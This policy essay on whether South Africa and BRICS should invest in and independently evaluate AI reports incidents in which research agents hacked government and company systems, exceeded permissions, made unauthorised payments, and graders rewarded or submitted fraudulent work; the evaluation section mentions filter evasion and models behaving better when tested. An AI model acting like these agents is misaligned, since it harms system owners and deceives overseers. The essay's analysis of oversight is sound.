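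South Africa has so far committed little of its own money. Lifestyle and Tech (2025) reported last December that a public-sector organisation was working to install a new high-performance computer, and that such systems take one to two years to design and bring into service. In New Delhi, Ramaphosa asked for investment but named no amount. The large sums on offer come from companies like Microsoft and pay for machines that those companies will own.

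### Is it worth the money?

Supporters of cheap access have a strong case. Norway's €20 million would buy a year of ChatGPT Plus for only about 100,000 people in a country of more than 60 million. But at $5 a pupil, the World Bank's figure for the Rori maths tutor in Ghana, it would teach more than four million children. Spread over the several years that a share in a supercomputer lasts, the money would teach closer to a million children a year, and the cost per pupil might well rise at that scale. Even so, it would be hard to justify to those children's parents spending the money on compute for researchers instead.

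The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists computing power as one of four things countries need to benefit fully from AI. The Bank's enthusiasm for "small AI" on everyday devices is an argument for starting with cheap, useful tools and adding computing power later. That order makes most sense in a country like Malawi, where the average person cannot afford even the cheap subscription and a national AI cluster would serve a few hundred people.

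The other side worries about what happens to countries that only buy AI. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates at an AI conference in Shanghai in July warned that advanced computing was becoming concentrated in rich economies and that fragmented rules could isolate emerging markets. Prashad similarly thinks the Global South should not just supply the copper and lithium that AI needs, and he calls for a spirit of "collective self-reliance". In New Delhi, Ramaphosa argued much the same about minerals. But Prashad also pointed out that some Kenyans cannot charge their phones, and self-reliance in AI will not do much for them until they are connected to the grid.

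The analogy with minerals is weaker than it looks. A country that smelts its own copper captures a profit that used to go to someone else, but it would capture very little by running its own copy of a free model, because most of the money goes to the chipmakers. Insurance is a better reason to build capacity. If a hospital network relies on a foreign model and the company withdraws it, doubles the price or changes how it behaves, the network needs something to switch to. The value of this insurance depends on how much the country relies on AI, and even South Africa relies on it only a little at the moment, so it makes little sense to pay for a huge amount of capacity now.

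However, some capacity takes so long to build that waiting would be a mistake. A government can buy chips in a year or two, when they will be better and cheaper, but it needs a decade to accumulate enough isiZulu medical text and years to train a team that knows how models fail. South Africa already has better access than most of its neighbours, plenty of programmers and several languages that are not a priority for any large company. It would do well to spend on testers and language data first, rent or borrow most of the compute, and put off the national data centre until its hospitals and schools have uses for it.

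## What do AI's dangers, and caution about them, cost countries that do not build it?

A country that puts off building a national data centre is still affected by the AI that others build. Ramaphosa did not explain how any of the dangers on his list would reach South Africa. Some would come from abroad whatever his government did. Others, like mass surveillance, depend much more on what South Africans do with AI, so slower progress in California would do little to prevent them.

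### Agents that broke into foreign systems

The clearest case of AI causing trouble across a border happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

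The direct damage was small. The agent read some program files and settings and created a test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The delay was more serious. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived, three months after the break-in happened.

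For almost a third of those three months, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not, and a legal duty to report quickly would have shortened that period. Only better monitoring inside OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days, and Australia itself was responsible for the last nine. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI conceded that it had bungled its response (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

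Services Australia has a round-the-clock cyber operations centre and testers who could confirm the weakness within days. A health department with two overworked IT staff might never have opened the email, or might not have received one, since OpenAI did not find or disclose every attack itself. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes how outside researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico.

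Medicare was one of many cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, and had usually taken months to discover or disclose them. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website, which OpenAI did not name, after the site refused its first request. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The July attack on Hugging Face also included attempts on four other companies, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (eNCA, 2026). *OpenAI's rogue agent problem keeps getting bigger* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

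The count will probably rise. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was also searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, which could take months. OpenAI says Hugging Face is still the worst case it has found. Some of the 100 may have had only an odd visit to their website, so the number is a better measure of the agents' reach than of the harm they did.

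The victims named here are all in rich countries. This may be because agents doing research go where the data is, or because poorer governments may be less likely to notice an agent's visit. Either way, a country that buys nothing from OpenAI can still be affected if it has a public website with something an agent is looking for.

Criminals who use AI on purpose are a bigger worry than stray research agents. MK cites a threat report in which Anthropic describes AI moving from assisting in cyber operations to orchestrating them, which lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer skilled people. The reduced need for skilled people matters most for poorer countries. A small municipality in Limpopo is hardly worth robbing if a skilled hacker's time is expensive, but it may be when an agent does the work for a few dollars.

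South Africa was an easy target even before AI agents could do much of the work of a cyberattack. In 2021 an attack on Transnet, the state freight company, stopped containers from moving through the port of Durban for days. In 2024 criminals disabled the computers of the National Health Laboratory Service, which runs blood tests for public hospitals, and doctors waited weeks for some results. These attacks don't show how much AI adds to the danger, and good figures on that are hard to find for any African country.

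### Call centres as a test of job losses

South Africa's outsourcing industry is a good place to look for job losses from AI, because the people who decide whether to automate the work are mostly abroad. Foreign companies hire South Africans to answer customer calls and, increasingly, to do accounts and IT work. About 60% of the industry's workers serve British clients. A London bank can replace its Cape Town agents with a chatbot without getting permission from anyone in South Africa or paying to retrain the agents.

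So far the business services industry is growing. It added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in 2025, its best result since 2018 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*). The Western Cape gained 13,056 of these jobs, up from 9,549 the year before, and young people filled about 90% of the national total (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Business services job opportunities on the rise*). Foreign firms are still investing. Atain, which opened a centre in Cape Town in August, plans to expand from about 1,500 employees to 2,100.

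The figures come from Business Process Enabling South Africa (BPESA), a trade association that has an interest in reporting good news. They also cover 2025, before the acceleration in AI that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026. A client with a two-year contract may not switch to a better chatbot until the contract ends, so job losses could come well after the technology improves.

BPESA has already lowered its expectations. The most ambitious scenario in a 2021 government plan had the industry creating 500,000 jobs by 2030. BPESA's chief executive, Reshni Singh, now expects it to add about 150,000 by then, including this year's (Mzekandaba, 2026, *BPO sector unlikely to reach 500 000 jobs target*). Singh's reasons included AI and clients' demand for more complex work, in roles that "are not going to scale". Even the reduced forecast is optimistic, because it requires about 30,000 new jobs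 a year from 2026 to 2030, more than the industry added in its best recent year.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of how far automation can go. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, equal to the work of 700 full-time employees. The following year its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had reduced the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people again (NextBillion, *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector*, 2026). This gives call-centre workers some reassurance, but not much, because the assistant did handle routine questions, Klarna kept it, and the chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

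South African managers describe a similar division of labour, in which AI takes the routine calls and leaves people with harder problems that take longer (Whitehead, 2026, *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*). If AI took half of a centre's calls and the remaining ones took 50% longer, the centre would need 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its former working hours. It would lose a quarter of its jobs unless it won a third more business. South Africa could win that business for some years by taking contracts from costlier countries, so the industry can grow there even while AI shrinks it worldwide.

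Harder calls also need more experienced people, which is bad for a country that uses call centres to give young people their first job. Unemployment reached 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and the number of unemployed people rose by 97,000 in those three months. That is nearly four times the number of jobs outsourcing added in a year, so the industry could not solve the problem alone. But it is one of the few ways left to sell many people's work abroad, now that manufacturing does less to help poor countries catch up than it once did. A slowdown in frontier AI development would protect some of the difficult work but very little of the routine work, because existing models can already take those calls.

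### Manipulation and surveillance

AI-made propaganda reaches South Africans through the phones they already own. Before the 2024 election, people there shared a fake video in which Donald Trump appeared to endorse the uMkhonto weSizwe party. The party did surprisingly well, but there are better explanations than one video, including that a former president, Jacob Zuma, led it. Experiments in Britain have found that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions. It is much less clear how well this works on South African voters in isiZulu. A chatbot with weak isiZulu is less persuasive, but its maker also has a harder time policing it.

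South Africa can do something about this danger without waiting for the AI companies. The WhatsApp fact-checks that Bowles and colleagues tested there were cheap and helped people recognise false claims.

Mass surveillance doesn't require a frontier model. Cameras that read number plates already watch many of Johannesburg's streets, and companies have sold face-recognition software for years. Newer models mainly add the ability to read through millions of messages, which used to take more police officers than any government could afford. The most likely culprit is a country's own government, perhaps using equipment from a foreign supplier, so the best protection is a court that can stop it. South Africa has such a court, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled, in a case brought by investigative journalists, that the law on intercepting communications lacked adequate safeguards. People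 in countries with weaker courts have more to fear, and slower AI development abroad would not help them much. Evidence on how much AI has added to surveillance in Africa is thin, partly because the governments responsible have no reason to publish that evidence.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

The evidence is thinnest for the two gravest dangers. AI might help somebody with little training to make a biological weapon, but that worry rests on tests and expert judgement more than on any known attack. It is much clearer how such an attack would affect a country that builds no AI, because air travellers could spread the disease there. Covid-19 reached African countries within weeks, but they got most of their vaccines more than a year later than rich countries did. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned travellers from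 the region.

In the New Delhi speech Ramaphosa also asked for stronger vaccine development, genomic surveillance and diagnostics for the Global South, according to SAnews. He did not connect these with AI, but they are probably the best defence a country like his has against biological weapons made with AI's help. They would be worth the money in ordinary epidemics even if no one ever made such a weapon.

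The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on loss of control. In the hospital-bed case, the agent repeatedly expressed doubts in its written reasoning about whether its actions were ethical, but it carried on. A second AI model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, marked some of the agent's responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that such graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training runs, which would make agents more likely to cheat again. On 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports.

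OpenAI clearly did not have full control of these agents, but people could still shut them down, which is far from a system that nobody can stop. The incidents don't show how likely such a system is. They do suggest that staying out of the AI race does not reduce a country's risk. The botnet that Amodei fears would hijack badly defended computers anywhere, and many of those are in poor countries. *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column in India's Business Standard, likewise says in its subtitle that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence".

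### Would a slowdown lock in the leaders?

Caution about AI can also do harm, and people in developing countries have good reason to ask who would bear it. MK, who supports a pause, warns that a pause without wider access would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". If governments stopped all developers at their current level, the leading companies would keep their position by law and no longer have to compete for it. They could also help write the new rules and make them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

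Suspicion of the companies' motives is fair but does not settle much. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, think that Amodei, Altman and Musk may be serving themselves by backing a slowdown, but also that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Those who object to a slowdown have interests too. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, opposes a coordinated slowdown and runs a company that is trying to catch up.

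Whether a slowdown preserves the leaders' advantage depends largely on its form. A ban on all large training runs would keep every company in its current position. A limit on how capable a model may be before it passes certain safety tests would stop the leader first, while a company six months behind could continue until it reached the same limit. Chinese developers would gain from that, which is one reason American opponents of a slowdown dislike it. Indian companies might gain a little. South Africa has no company in the race whose position a slowdown could preserve.

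South Africa uses frontier AI rather than building it. Slowing its development would still leave users the existing tools, which most people in the Global South have yet to try. Altman also wrote that AI will keep advancing rapidly, but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

This reply is right about the next few years but less convincing after that. Today's cheap tools were developed from earlier frontier models, so if frontier development slows now, the cheap tools of 2030 will be worse than they would have been, and probably worse at isiZulu too.

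### A model of the gap

A little mathematics helps to show when that cost arrives. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let F be the level of frontier AI and L the level of AI that people in a poorer country actually get to use. Local use equals a share s of what the frontier was k years earlier:

L(t) = s × F(t − k).

If the frontier grows at a continuous rate g, then F(t − k) = F(t) × exp(−gk), and dividing by F(t) gives

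L/F = s × exp(−gk).

The country's relative position therefore depends on how fast the frontier moves as well as on how late the country is. With a three-year delay and g = 1.0, the frontier becomes about 2.7 times as capable every year, and the country's capability as a share of the frontier's, exp(−gk), is about 0.05. If a slowdown cuts g to 0.5, the frontier becomes about 1.6 times as capable every year, and the country's share eventually rises to 0.22. The slowdown alone raises that share more than fourfold.

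The table sets s to 1 and the frontier to 100 at the moment the slowdown begins.

| Years after the slowdown begins | Frontier, no slowdown | Frontier, slowdown | Local use, no slowdown | Local use, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,009 | 448 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 14,841 | 1,218 | 739 | 272 |

Local users lose nothing in the first three years of the slowdown, because they are still working through models that companies built before it. Their losses begin after that, and by the fifth year local use is 272 instead of the 739 it could have been. The gap between local users and the leaders narrows only because the leaders lose even more.

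Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the AI is for. A pupil wants the best tutor available, however far it trails the best model in San Francisco, and so is better off with 739. For a hospital defending itself against hackers, the gap matters a great deal. If the attackers have frontier models, their AI is about 20 times ahead of the hospital's without a slowdown and about 4.5 times ahead with one. The effect on call-centre workers is harder to judge, because better local tools make them more productive while better frontier models help their clients replace them. A slowdown therefore deprives poorer countries of some benefits in schools and clinics, mostly later on, but protects them where they face somebody with better AI.

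The model treats capability as a single number and assumes that benefits grow in proportion to it, which is surely wrong for an AI tutor that already teaches fractions well. With diminishing returns, the drop from 739 to 272 would matter much less than it appears to. The model also assumes that everyone complies with the slowdown, and it leaves out every harm that a slowdown might prevent, even though preventing harm is the reason for having one.

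Its most important simplification is that s and k never change. The delay may be under a year for a well-run clinic like Penda's in Nairobi and ten years for one that still keeps paper records. Governments could use a slowdown to shorten the delay. If they cut it from three years to one, local use in the fifth year would still reach 739, even with a slower frontier. This would not work indefinitely, because by the sixth year they would need to remove the delay entirely to break even.

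Restrictions that come with a slowdown can also lengthen the delay. If they raised it from three years to five, local use in the fifth year would be 100 instead of 272, the same proportional loss as from halving the frontier's growth. A developing country should therefore care at least as much about how a slowdown affects its access to AI as about the slowdown itself.

### Which safeguards shut countries out

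Incident reporting places almost no burden on users. A company that must tell a foreign government about a break-in within days needs a few more staff, and users in Durban keep their tools. OpenAI updated its own reporting framework in September after six new incidents came to light, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*. But a voluntary framework lets the company decide what counts as an incident and whom to tell. Australia's experience also suggests that a government needs a published address for such warnings and someone to check it, even at weekends.

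AI companies can also contain their models better without burdening anyone else. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. That block would probably have prevented the Medicare break-in, and it takes nothing away from ChatGPT users.

Audits of frontier developers burden users a little more. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who will have offices, badges and company laptops, so most of the expense falls on the companies. Altman concedes that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs", some of which may reach users as higher prices or later releases. In the gap model, an audit that delayed every release by two months would reduce local use by about 8% at the slower rate of growth. That is a modest loss in exchange for knowing what a model can do before a hospital relies on it. The burden would be heavy if regulators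 demanded the same audit from a four-person company in Nairobi that adapts an open-weight model for farmers. Safeguards that rise with capability, as Ramaphosa proposed, should avoid that.

Limits on open-weight models would do much more harm to countries like South Africa, whose hopes of sovereign AI capacity depend on them. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so they will soon reach whatever level regulators consider dangerous. Countries that rely on them could then keep using the copies they already have, but they would have to rent newer models from a foreign company. This would matter less for services such as answering pregnant women's questions, which don't require a model that can plan a cyberattack.

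Developing countries have interests on both sides of this dispute. An open model that a Johannesburg start-up adapts for isiZulu is also available to a gang that attacks the city's hospitals, which are worse defended than London's. It is probably sensible to test open-weight models for a few specific dangers before release and not restrict them otherwise. A ban on all open-weight models above a certain size would harm the start-up much more than a well-funded criminal, who can steal or buy access to a closed model.

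Poorer countries have less influence over limits on chip exports than over any other AI safeguard, because the United States decides who may buy the best chips. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration published a rule that would have capped most countries, including South Africa, at roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about two years. Donald Trump's administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect. Cassava's planned AI factory was to begin with about 3,000 chips, so even that unpopular rule would have left South Africa plenty of room. A complete ban would do more harm, and so would a licence that took a year to arrive, because the chips would be out of date by then. Restrictions aimed at China could also affect South Africa by leaving Chinese companies with too few chips to supply the cloud platform that Xi proposed.

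Restricting access to the strongest cyber-defence models may harm poorer countries. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so its maker has a reason to give it to selected defenders first. When those defenders repair widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, including a hospital in Durban. But governments also run systems they built themselves, as Australia did with its Medicare portal, and no American bank or software company will check those for them. If the selected defenders are all in rich countries, the systems that poorer governments built will stay unrepaired while attackers' tools improve. Companies could reduce this risk cheaply by including national cyber-response teams from Africa, Asia and Latin America among the first users.

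## Could BRICS run an independent evaluation of AI?

BRICS could test open-weight models without asking permission, and its members could easily pay for a small laboratory to do it. Testing American companies' closed models would be much harder, because a proper test needs the maker's help and BRICS has no power to demand it. Whether Ramaphosa's mechanism could work depends on what an evaluation requires, and he did not say which models he had in mind or what the evaluators would do with them.

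### How evaluators test a model

Suppose a South African team wants to know whether a new model could help criminals disable a hospital's computers, as criminals disabled those of the National Health Laboratory Service in 2024. The team first needs a question that a test can answer, such as "Can the model, working alone, get into a copy of a hospital's patient records within eight hours?" "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision they hope to inform and ask which results would change it, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a page from Britain's AI Security Institute.

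BRICS would have the most trouble with the next step, getting access to the model. Ordinary customers use a closed model over the internet, with filters that block many hacking requests. Such a test partly measures the filters, and the company may close the account of anyone who keeps making those requests. The team would learn more from a version without filters, because criminals often find ways around them, but only the maker can supply one. If the model is open-weight, the team can download it and remove most of the safeguards itself.

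The team then builds the test. For the hospital, it needs a mock computer network with realistic weaknesses, which might take a few security specialists several months. Singapore's institute discusses how to test the whole system people will use, including its tools, and not only the model inside it. The team must also keep some details secret, or a developer could train its next model on the test and criminals could learn from it. Canada's institute wants evaluators to state their aims and methods clearly but withhold such details.

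A model does not do the same thing every time, so the team runs the test repeatedly. It also varies the instructions, the tools and the time allowed, which evaluators call elicitation, because a model that fails may only have had a poor set-up. Rare failures need the most compute. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, then

chance of seeing it at least once in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that a model broke into a real organisation in about one run in 47,000. At that rate, a team that ran the model 1,000 times would have a 2% chance of seeing a break-in. It would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. At a dollar a run, a low price for an agent that works for hours, testing one model for one danger would cost about $141,000.

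Somebody then has to judge the results. If the model breaks into the mock hospital's computer systems but a free hacking program does too, the model adds little to the danger. Other AI models can grade thousands of runs quickly, but people need to check their grading, as OpenAI's trouble with its own graders shows. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

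Finally, the results go to someone who has agreed beforehand what to do about them, since otherwise no one is committed to acting on a worrying result. A hospital might refuse to connect any model that gets in more than once in ten attempts, or a regulator might require repairs before the model goes on sale.

| Step | People | Compute | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the danger | A few specialists, and the officials who will use the result | None | Not needed |
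| Get access | Negotiators and lawyers for a closed model | Enough to run the model, if it is open-weight | Essential for full access to a closed model |
| Build the test | Experts in hacking, biology or a language, for months | Little | Not needed |
| Run it | Engineers | Most of the total | Needed for a closed model |
| Judge the result | Experts who can read the records of each run | Some, if AI does the grading | Useful, since the maker can share the model's full reasoning |
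| Act on it | Officials with legal or buying power | None | Not needed if the law or a contract gives that power |

Even a thorough test can miss dangers that appear only when a model interacts with other AI systems and unexpected users. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, therefore calls for monitoring after release. It also calls for developers to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that a system's design is safe. This could suit poorer countries, because checking a company's argument takes good scientists but far less compute than building one. But a company has a strong incentive to make its argument look better than it is, so the scientists would still need to run some tests of their own.

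### Who evaluates AI now

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, after giving its forerunner £100 million. AISI tests frontier models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, sometimes before release. Even a rich country with a generous budget has depended on AI companies agreeing to these tests.

AISI also coordinates an international network of government bodies that work on testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Kenya is the only developing country among them, and none of them belongs to BRICS. The network mostly develops common methods. In July 2026 it finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers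 how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep proper records. Members have also run some tests together, including one in 2025 that covered ten languages, among them Kiswahili but not isiZulu.

India and China each set up a national AI safety body in early 2025. A BRICS evaluation could build on these bodies, though neither yet has AISI's record of testing other countries' frontier models.

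The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research but does not test models. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel may not consider military AI or tell governments what to do. But UN officials cannot change its findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

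The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report also said that governments need evidence before they can act sensibly, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

The panel has the same problem with its own timetable. The complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to the panel's report, as covered in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. At those rates, AI will be able to handle tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as complex by then (2 to the power of 10/7 and 10/4).

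The panel can respond faster by writing short briefs on particular events. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the panel released an assessment of the incident. It found that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The simplest lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The brief came out eight days after Ramaphosa's speech and is quite close to what "independent scientific evaluation" suggests.

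Governments discussed the first report at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a meeting and does not test models or review studies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities there. Xinhua also reported that Song Haitao, a member of the panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, said the Global South generally lacks the means to do technical assessments and safety audits. Song's assessment supports Ramaphosa's case for pairing evaluation with investment.

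China has created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua reported that by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders, and allAfrica's *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (2026) lists South Africa. At least six of the eleven BRICS members, including China, therefore belong.

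WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, but none of these involves testing. WAICO also aims to promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, which members could interpret to include testing. Ramaphosa may have preferred BRICS because it has no permanent host, whereas WAICO is based in the country whose companies its evaluators would most need to examine. He did not explain his choice, and proposing a second new body two months after joining the first is slightly awkward.

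### Do the comparisons with other industries hold?

Ramaphosa compared AI with aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and finance. All four have outside checks, but the checks work in quite different ways.

The UN agency that grew out of aviation's 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention, sets standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The country that builds an aircraft, rather than the agency, certifies it, and other countries mostly accept that certificate. This system avoids much duplicated work, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators had certified while leaving much of the checking to Boeing. The second of two crashes happened in March 2019 in Ethiopia, now a BRICS member. China grounded the aircraft the next day, two days before the United States did. Ethiopia used its right under the treaty to lead the investigation and sent the flight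 recorders to France.

A similar rule would be useful for AI. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it. If countries had a right to investigate AI incidents on their territory, OpenAI would have had to hand over its records. BRICS cannot impose that rule on an American company, but its members could grant one another the right to investigate.

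Nuclear power is a weaker comparison than it sounds. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, which they can do because governments have signed agreements to admit them. National regulators are largely responsible for reactor safety, though countries can invite international reviews. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after which the agency spent about two years checking its account. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI model is a file that can be copied, possibly without leaving a trace, so a similar inspection of AI would have to concentrate on chips and data centres.

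Medicine regulation is a better guide for a country with few experts. The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) inherited a backlog of about 16,000 applications when it began work in 2018. It could not examine every one from scratch, so it often relies on reviews by regulators it trusts, including those of the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan. SAHPRA still makes the final decision, but in the lightest procedure it mainly checks that the product is the same one the foreign regulator approved. In a fuller procedure, its staff read the foreign regulator's complete report and do their own review of the parts where South African conditions may differ.

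In October 2021 SAHPRA used that freedom against a BRICS partner when it declined, for the time being, to approve Russia's Sputnik V vaccine. Earlier trials, one of them in South Africa, had linked the type of modified virus used in the vaccine to a higher risk of HIV infection in some men. Sputnik's developers called the concern unfounded. A regulator in a country with little HIV might reasonably have decided differently, so SAHPRA cannot simply copy foreign approvals.

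South Africa could treat AI in much the same way. It could rely on AISI or a similar body for the expensive tests of hacking and biological weapons, whose results are roughly the same in Pretoria as in London. Its own staff could then test what foreign evaluators neglect, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests in isiZulu.

But this would be harder than with medicines. Regulators see a drug company's full data because the company cannot sell without approval, while AISI sees only what companies agree to show it. Foreign evaluators would also have to share details they keep secret. Britain might share them with South Africa under a confidentiality agreement, but is unlikely to share them with a BRICS body that includes Russia. A company can also change the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a tablet stays the same after approval. With an open-weight model, though, a clinic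 can compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that it has the version the evaluators tested.

The comparison with finance helps Ramaphosa most. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on rules for banks, has no legal authority and works by consensus. Its members write the rules into their own law, and the committee publishes assessments of whether they have done so. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa are all members. The committee is evidence that a forum without binding powers can produce rules that countries follow, though its rules did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. But it depends on every member having a bank supervisor with legal powers, and few BRICS members have anything similar for AI.

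### A panel that reviews evidence

A review panel would be the easiest kind of evaluation for BRICS to set up. Twenty or thirty scientists would read published tests and incident reports and write an assessment, at a cost of perhaps a few million dollars a year. Ramaphosa may have meant such a panel, since Mzekandaba's article summarises his proposal as a request for an "independent international panel".

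The national science academies could supply the scientists. The academies of eight members, including South Africa, endorsed a joint statement from the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) that proposes an AI research network. Its work would include shared standards and the "benchmarking of AI tools". No academy from Iran, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates was listed as endorsing it. The academies would also need to recruit people who know how frontier models fail.

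American companies could not block such a panel, since it would need nothing from them, but they would still largely decide what it knew. OpenAI usually took months to disclose its agents' break-ins, and a panel that relied on published evidence would have learned of them no sooner than the press did. BRICS governments could give the panel new evidence by sharing reports of AI incidents from their own networks.

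China's influence would be harder to deal with. The panel could adopt the UN's rule that members serve in a personal capacity and that no government approves the findings. But a Chinese scientist who criticised a leading Chinese company might still face consequences at home. Panels also tend to soften their language so that their members can agree. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the UN experts agreed on a definition of AI that avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. A BRICS panel with Chinese and Russian members would probably avoid even more subjects.

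The most damaging objection is that a BRICS evaluation would duplicate the work of the UN panel, which already has experts from every region. SAnews reported that BRICS foreign ministers asked in September 2025 for AI governance under the UN. *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (闫, 2026) reports that China told the Geneva meeting that the UN should be the "main channel". A second opinion would be valuable if the second panel had different evidence, since one panel can miss things. If both read the same papers, South Africa would do better to help the UN panel produce more briefs like the one on Hugging Face.

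### A shared laboratory for open-weight models

A laboratory that tested open-weight models would add more, since neither the UN panel nor WAICO tests anything. Four servers able to run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at $400,000 each and replaced every three years, would cost about $530,000 a year. Forty staff at an average of $75,000 would cost another $3 million. With a building, electricity and security, the total might be about $5 million a year. These are rough guesses, and larger models would need more servers, but five governments could share the cost without much difficulty.

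BRICS countries might not have to buy the servers. India had about 38,000 AI chips available through a public scheme in February 2026 and planned to add 20,000, according to *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026). Four servers would use 32 chips, less than 0.1% of the existing supply. Finding forty people who can analyze a model's inner workings would be harder, because AI companies pay them very well.

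The laboratory could test any open-weight model without American consent, including those released by American companies. But it could not properly test closed frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to outside evaluators, but they will not give company laptops to a team that includes Russian and Chinese officials. BRICS membership may make access harder to get, since either company might consider a request from South Africa or India alone.

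The laboratory would therefore usually see a dangerous ability some months after it first appeared in a closed model. It would also tend to see open-weight models only after publication, when nobody can recall them. To solve this, developers would have to give the laboratory their models earlier. The open-source community that Xi has offered BRICS could encourage this by declining to host a model until the laboratory had tested it. A developer could still publish elsewhere but would lose some goodwill in the markets that China is courting.

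The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China would in effect be helping to judge its own companies. Jiang's report proposes "BRICS Guidelines for AI Security Assessment and Certification" and common rules for auditing algorithms, and suggests drawing on China's technical advantages to write them. China has the expertise, but if it wrote the tests, it could favour its own companies without cheating, for instance by testing more for political content, which Chinese regulators already check, than for hacking.

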